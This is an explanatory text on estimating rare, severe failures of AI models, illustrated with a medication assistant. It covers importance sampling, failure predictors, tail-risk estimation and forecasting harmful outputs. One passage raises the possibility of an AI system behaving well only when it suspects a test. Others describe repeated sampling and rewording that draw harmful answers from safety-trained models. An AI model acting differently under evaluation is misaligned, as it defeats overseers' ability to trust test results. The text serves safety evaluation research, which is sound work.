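Cost weights, prioritised sampling and adversarial training can all improve a model on the dangers its developers anticipated without making serious failures much rarer in use. Average accuracy won't show whether these failures have become rarer, and random testing needs millions of trials to measure a one-in-a-million failure. Developers can get by with far fewer trials by testing more where they expect trouble, but the resulting estimate may leave out a danger that nobody suspected.

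### What to report besides accuracy

Suppose the company tests the medication assistant before and after adding cost weights, using 100,000 new questions, 100 of them about overdoses. As before, a routine error costs 1 and an overdose error costs 1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 97.99% | 97.50% |
| Routine errors | 1,998 of 99,900 | 2,498 of 99,900 |
| Overdose errors | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
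| Expected cost per question | 0.120 | 0.045 |

Accuracy fell by half a percentage point while the expected cost fell by more than 60%, so a company that looked only at accuracy would reject the safer model.

Expected cost can mislead too. An average of 0.1 per question could come from one muddled answer in every 10 questions or one mishandled overdose in every 10,000. The company therefore also needs the failure rate at each level of severity, and the routine error rate, to show any loss of routine accuracy that came with the improvement. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) likewise treats the probability of failure, the rate of a specified event and the expected severity as separate measures.

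The improvement in the table is based on only 12 wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the overdose error rate runs from about 5% to 18% before the change and from 0.2% to 7% after it. If the error rates stayed the same with 1,000 overdose questions instead of 100, the two intervals would no longer overlap.

### What a clean test proves

If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent trials contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when np reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n trials without a failure, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that

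$$p\;\le\;\frac{3}{n}$$

If 100 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind imagine a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would then need 300 million test miles without a crash to be confident that the car is worth releasing.

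Showing an improvement takes even more testing. To show that training had halved a one-in-a-million failure rate, developers would need about 24 million trials of each version. They would expect 24 failures before the training and 12 after, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the graders recognise every failure. A thousand rewordings of one question don't count as a thousand independent trials. If the graders catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

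Testing for a danger takes far fewer trials when we know how common it is. Since 0.1% of patients' questions concern overdoses, 3,000 trials without a failure on randomly chosen overdose questions bound the rate of overdose failures at about one per million questions overall. Sampling from all patients' questions would take three million trials to reach the same bound.

### Testing a suspected danger more often

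Importance-sampled evaluation extends this idea to a test that covers every kind of question but favours some of them. If real questions follow the distribution p(x) and test questions follow q(x), the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the model fails on question i and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the correction weight, which plays the same part here as in training.

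Suppose the company suspects that its model handles questions about combining two painkillers badly. These make up 0.1% of real questions, but the company makes them 10% of its test questions, 100 times their real share.

| | Two painkillers | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real questions | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Share of test questions | 10% | 90% |
| Correction weight | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Trials | 1,000 | 9,000 |
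| Failures | 20 | 0 |

The estimate is 20 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 20 failures per million real questions. Without the 0.01 correction, it would be 2,000 per million. With random testing, the company would have needed about a million questions to find 20 such failures, 100 times as many as it used.

The company has measured the danger it suspected fairly precisely, but it knows much less about everything else. The 9,000 trials on everything else had no failures, which only shows that the failure rate there is below 333 per million. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 20 to 131 per million.

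Uesato and colleagues prove that if a model's behaviour varies from one trial to the next, the best test draws each input in proportion to its real frequency times the square root of its failure probability. By the same argument, a test to estimate expected cost should also multiply by the cost of the failure. Developers have to predict the failure probabilities, because nobody knows them in advance.

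### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide many examples for training a failure predictor. Uesato and colleagues trained one agent to keep a simulated human body standing. In the median case it fell once in 110,000 episodes, although its whole training had taken fewer than 300,000. It had fallen far more often earlier in training, so they used records from that period to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from an episode's starting conditions. The network only has to get the relative risks right, because testers would choose the same starting conditions even if it overstated every risk tenfold.

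Their other agent steered a simulated car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random standing poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, it used the predictor for importance sampling. The search figures below are medians over five agents. The estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

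| | Driving | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Estimating the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14-fold | 34-fold |

Estimation saves less because it has to cover every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first one it finds. The time saving was also smaller. Finding a fall was 61 times faster than with random testing, including the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor.

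Uesato and colleagues also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. They usually found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, but they found none for one of the five standing agents, because it had learned to handle those poses while still falling from others. A company that tests the medication assistant on the same overdose questions it trained on could be misled in the same way.

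The predictor also helped choose between versions of a model. Of 50 versions of the standing agent, 36 never failed in random testing, so random testing couldn't rank them. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one that random testing would have selected. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so the newest version wasn't necessarily the safest.

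### When the predictor overlooks a kind of failure

The method works only if strong agents fail in ways related to how weak ones fail. Suppose the medication assistant fails on ten tablet questions and ten skin-patch questions in every million questions it receives. A predictor trained on an older version rates tablet questions as risky and patch questions as safe, so the company tests tablet questions 100 times more often than they occur and patch questions a hundredth as often. In 10,000 trials, the company can expect ten tablet failures and 0.001 patch failures.

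About 99.9% of such tests would therefore give an estimate near ten per million, half the true rate. In the remaining 0.1%, one patch failure with a correction weight of 100 would add 10,000 per million. The estimate is right on average but almost always too low, and the company cannot see this from the error bars because it calculates them from the failures it found. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

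After cost-weighted training, there is a particular risk that developers will test the model most heavily where they have already improved it. This will happen if they use the same list of dangers to set the weights and to design the test.

Mixing in some ordinary inputs, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* does, helps only partly, as in training. If a tenth of the trials are ordinary questions, no correction weight can exceed 10. This keeps the estimate from swinging wildly, but the 1,000 ordinary questions have only a 1% chance of including a patch failure. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a full random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of trials.

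### Rare questions and rare answers in language models

Language models often fail on similar inputs, which makes it efficient to focus testing on those inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* tests models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers can be changed. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The testing program starts with random versions of a problem, records which names and numbers appear in the failures, and draws those more often in the next round. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer answers than uniform sampling for an equally precise estimate. Two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate on one problem differed 2.4-fold in their failure rates. But the program needs some initial failures to work from, and the paper leaves out pairs of models and problems for which it found too few.

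A language model can also give a safe answer to a question many times before giving a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the models answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

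Angell and colleagues measured such small probabilities with fewer samples by altering a model's internal activations so that it misbehaved more often. They then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain repeated sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and it misses any harm that the language model judging the answers fails to recognise.

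Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated risk of a harmful answer. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful answer, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings the chance was 1.5 in a thousand. Finding no harmful answers to one wording of an overdose question is therefore weak evidence that other wordings are safe.

### Estimating a risk without finding a failure

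The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure when no search can find an example. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is strongly active on 1% of inputs. The chance of a flagged action is 1% if the features always occur together, but $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, if they are independent, which is far too small to measure by sampling. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how the features are related.

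The simplest version of the proposal approximates the activations in each layer with a bell curve and carries the approximation forward to the next layer. The Alignment Research Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed because it loses track of relationships between values. For example, a network might compute a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, compute it again in the next, and check that the two match. They always match, but a method that treats them as separate coin flips would estimate a 50% chance of a match.

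Part of the motivation is that an AI system might behave well only when it suspects a test. It might slip up too rarely for testers to notice, yet often enough for a good estimate to distinguish it from a harmless system. Such an estimate would require a detector that recognises the harmful action and a test distribution that includes the situations in which the system would take it, and the Center doesn't yet know how to guarantee either.

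In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared estimates of this kind with importance sampling on three very small language models. The rare event was that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

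The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely. The main alternative split each recorded activation into two parts, assumed the parts were independent, and paired every first part with every second part, turning n real samples into n² artificial ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

Wu and Hilton still favour further work on the alternative because of how developers could use it in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training on the failures that the sampling finds, whereas training it to lower the alternative estimate might reduce the risk of failures that nobody has an example of. However, these estimates cover only single-token outputs, which are much simpler than a paragraph of dangerous medical advice.

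Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Their method breaks a rare event into steps. If a tenth of activations pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, six steps reach a probability of one in a million.

The best method depended on how wrong estimates were penalised. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the stepwise method was more accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, Wu and Hilton's pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Developers therefore have to decide how bad each kind of error is even when choosing how to measure failures.

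In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for severe behaviour by raising a severity threshold in steps. At each step, their program keeps the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour and generates similar ones. It needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. They measured excessively long or repetitive output in 12 models, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

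For the medication assistant, the severity scale could measure how far a recommended dose exceeds the safe maximum. The steps would help only if questions that produce slightly excessive doses resemble those that produce lethal ones.

### Forecasting from smaller samples

A company may also want to know what will happen when far more people use a model than took part in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each test question's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score

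$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolate from it. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions therefore multiplies −log p for the riskiest question by about the same factor.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions to the medication assistant has a 0.01% chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is this chance, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If the same factor applies to each of the next two tenfold increases in the number of questions, −log p falls to 3.9, so the riskiest of 100,000 questions should have about a 2% chance.

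In their main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. Across the main tests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to compute, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

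Jones and colleagues also found that many small risks can add up to a large one even when no single question looks risky.

The forecasts assume that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions, and that the straight line continues beyond them. The line is fitted to only ten points, so one unusual question can shift the result. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with direct estimates of harmful answers and accurately predicted the worst risks among requests they had held back. The test was fairly easy because they split the requests at random, and many of the held-back requests were rewordings of requests in the sample.

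Developers can get closer to the real mix of conversations by replaying past ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took earlier ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After each release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones. The two were strongly correlated, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low (1.7 cases per 100,000, against a real rate of 35.2), mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce the live system closely enough. Across all 20 kinds, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half.

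Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. But for rare disasters, replay has the same limits as random testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling, as in the painkiller example.

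### Warning signs

Developers should be suspicious of an apparent improvement in any of these cases:

- Only the reweighted kinds of example improve, or they improve only on data from the same source as the training set, as happened with the Polish content classifier.
- False alarms increase. An assistant that sends everyone to emergency help never misses an overdose. To make a fair comparison, the company can set each version's threshold so that both refer the same number of routine patients, and then count the missed overdoses.
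- The predicted probabilities become less accurate, even after the company removes the effect of any training weights.
- A small change in the costs reverses the result. In the first table of this section, eight fewer overdose errors make up for 500 extra routine errors as long as an overdose error costs more than 62.5, so the new version wins even if the true cost is 500 instead of 1,000. If the break-even point were 900, the choice would depend on a guess.
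- The test cases are too similar to the training cases. Rewordings of training questions can show that the assistant remembers the right answers without showing that it recognises an overdose. People who haven't seen the training data should write some of the test questions, and the company should keep those questions out of later training.
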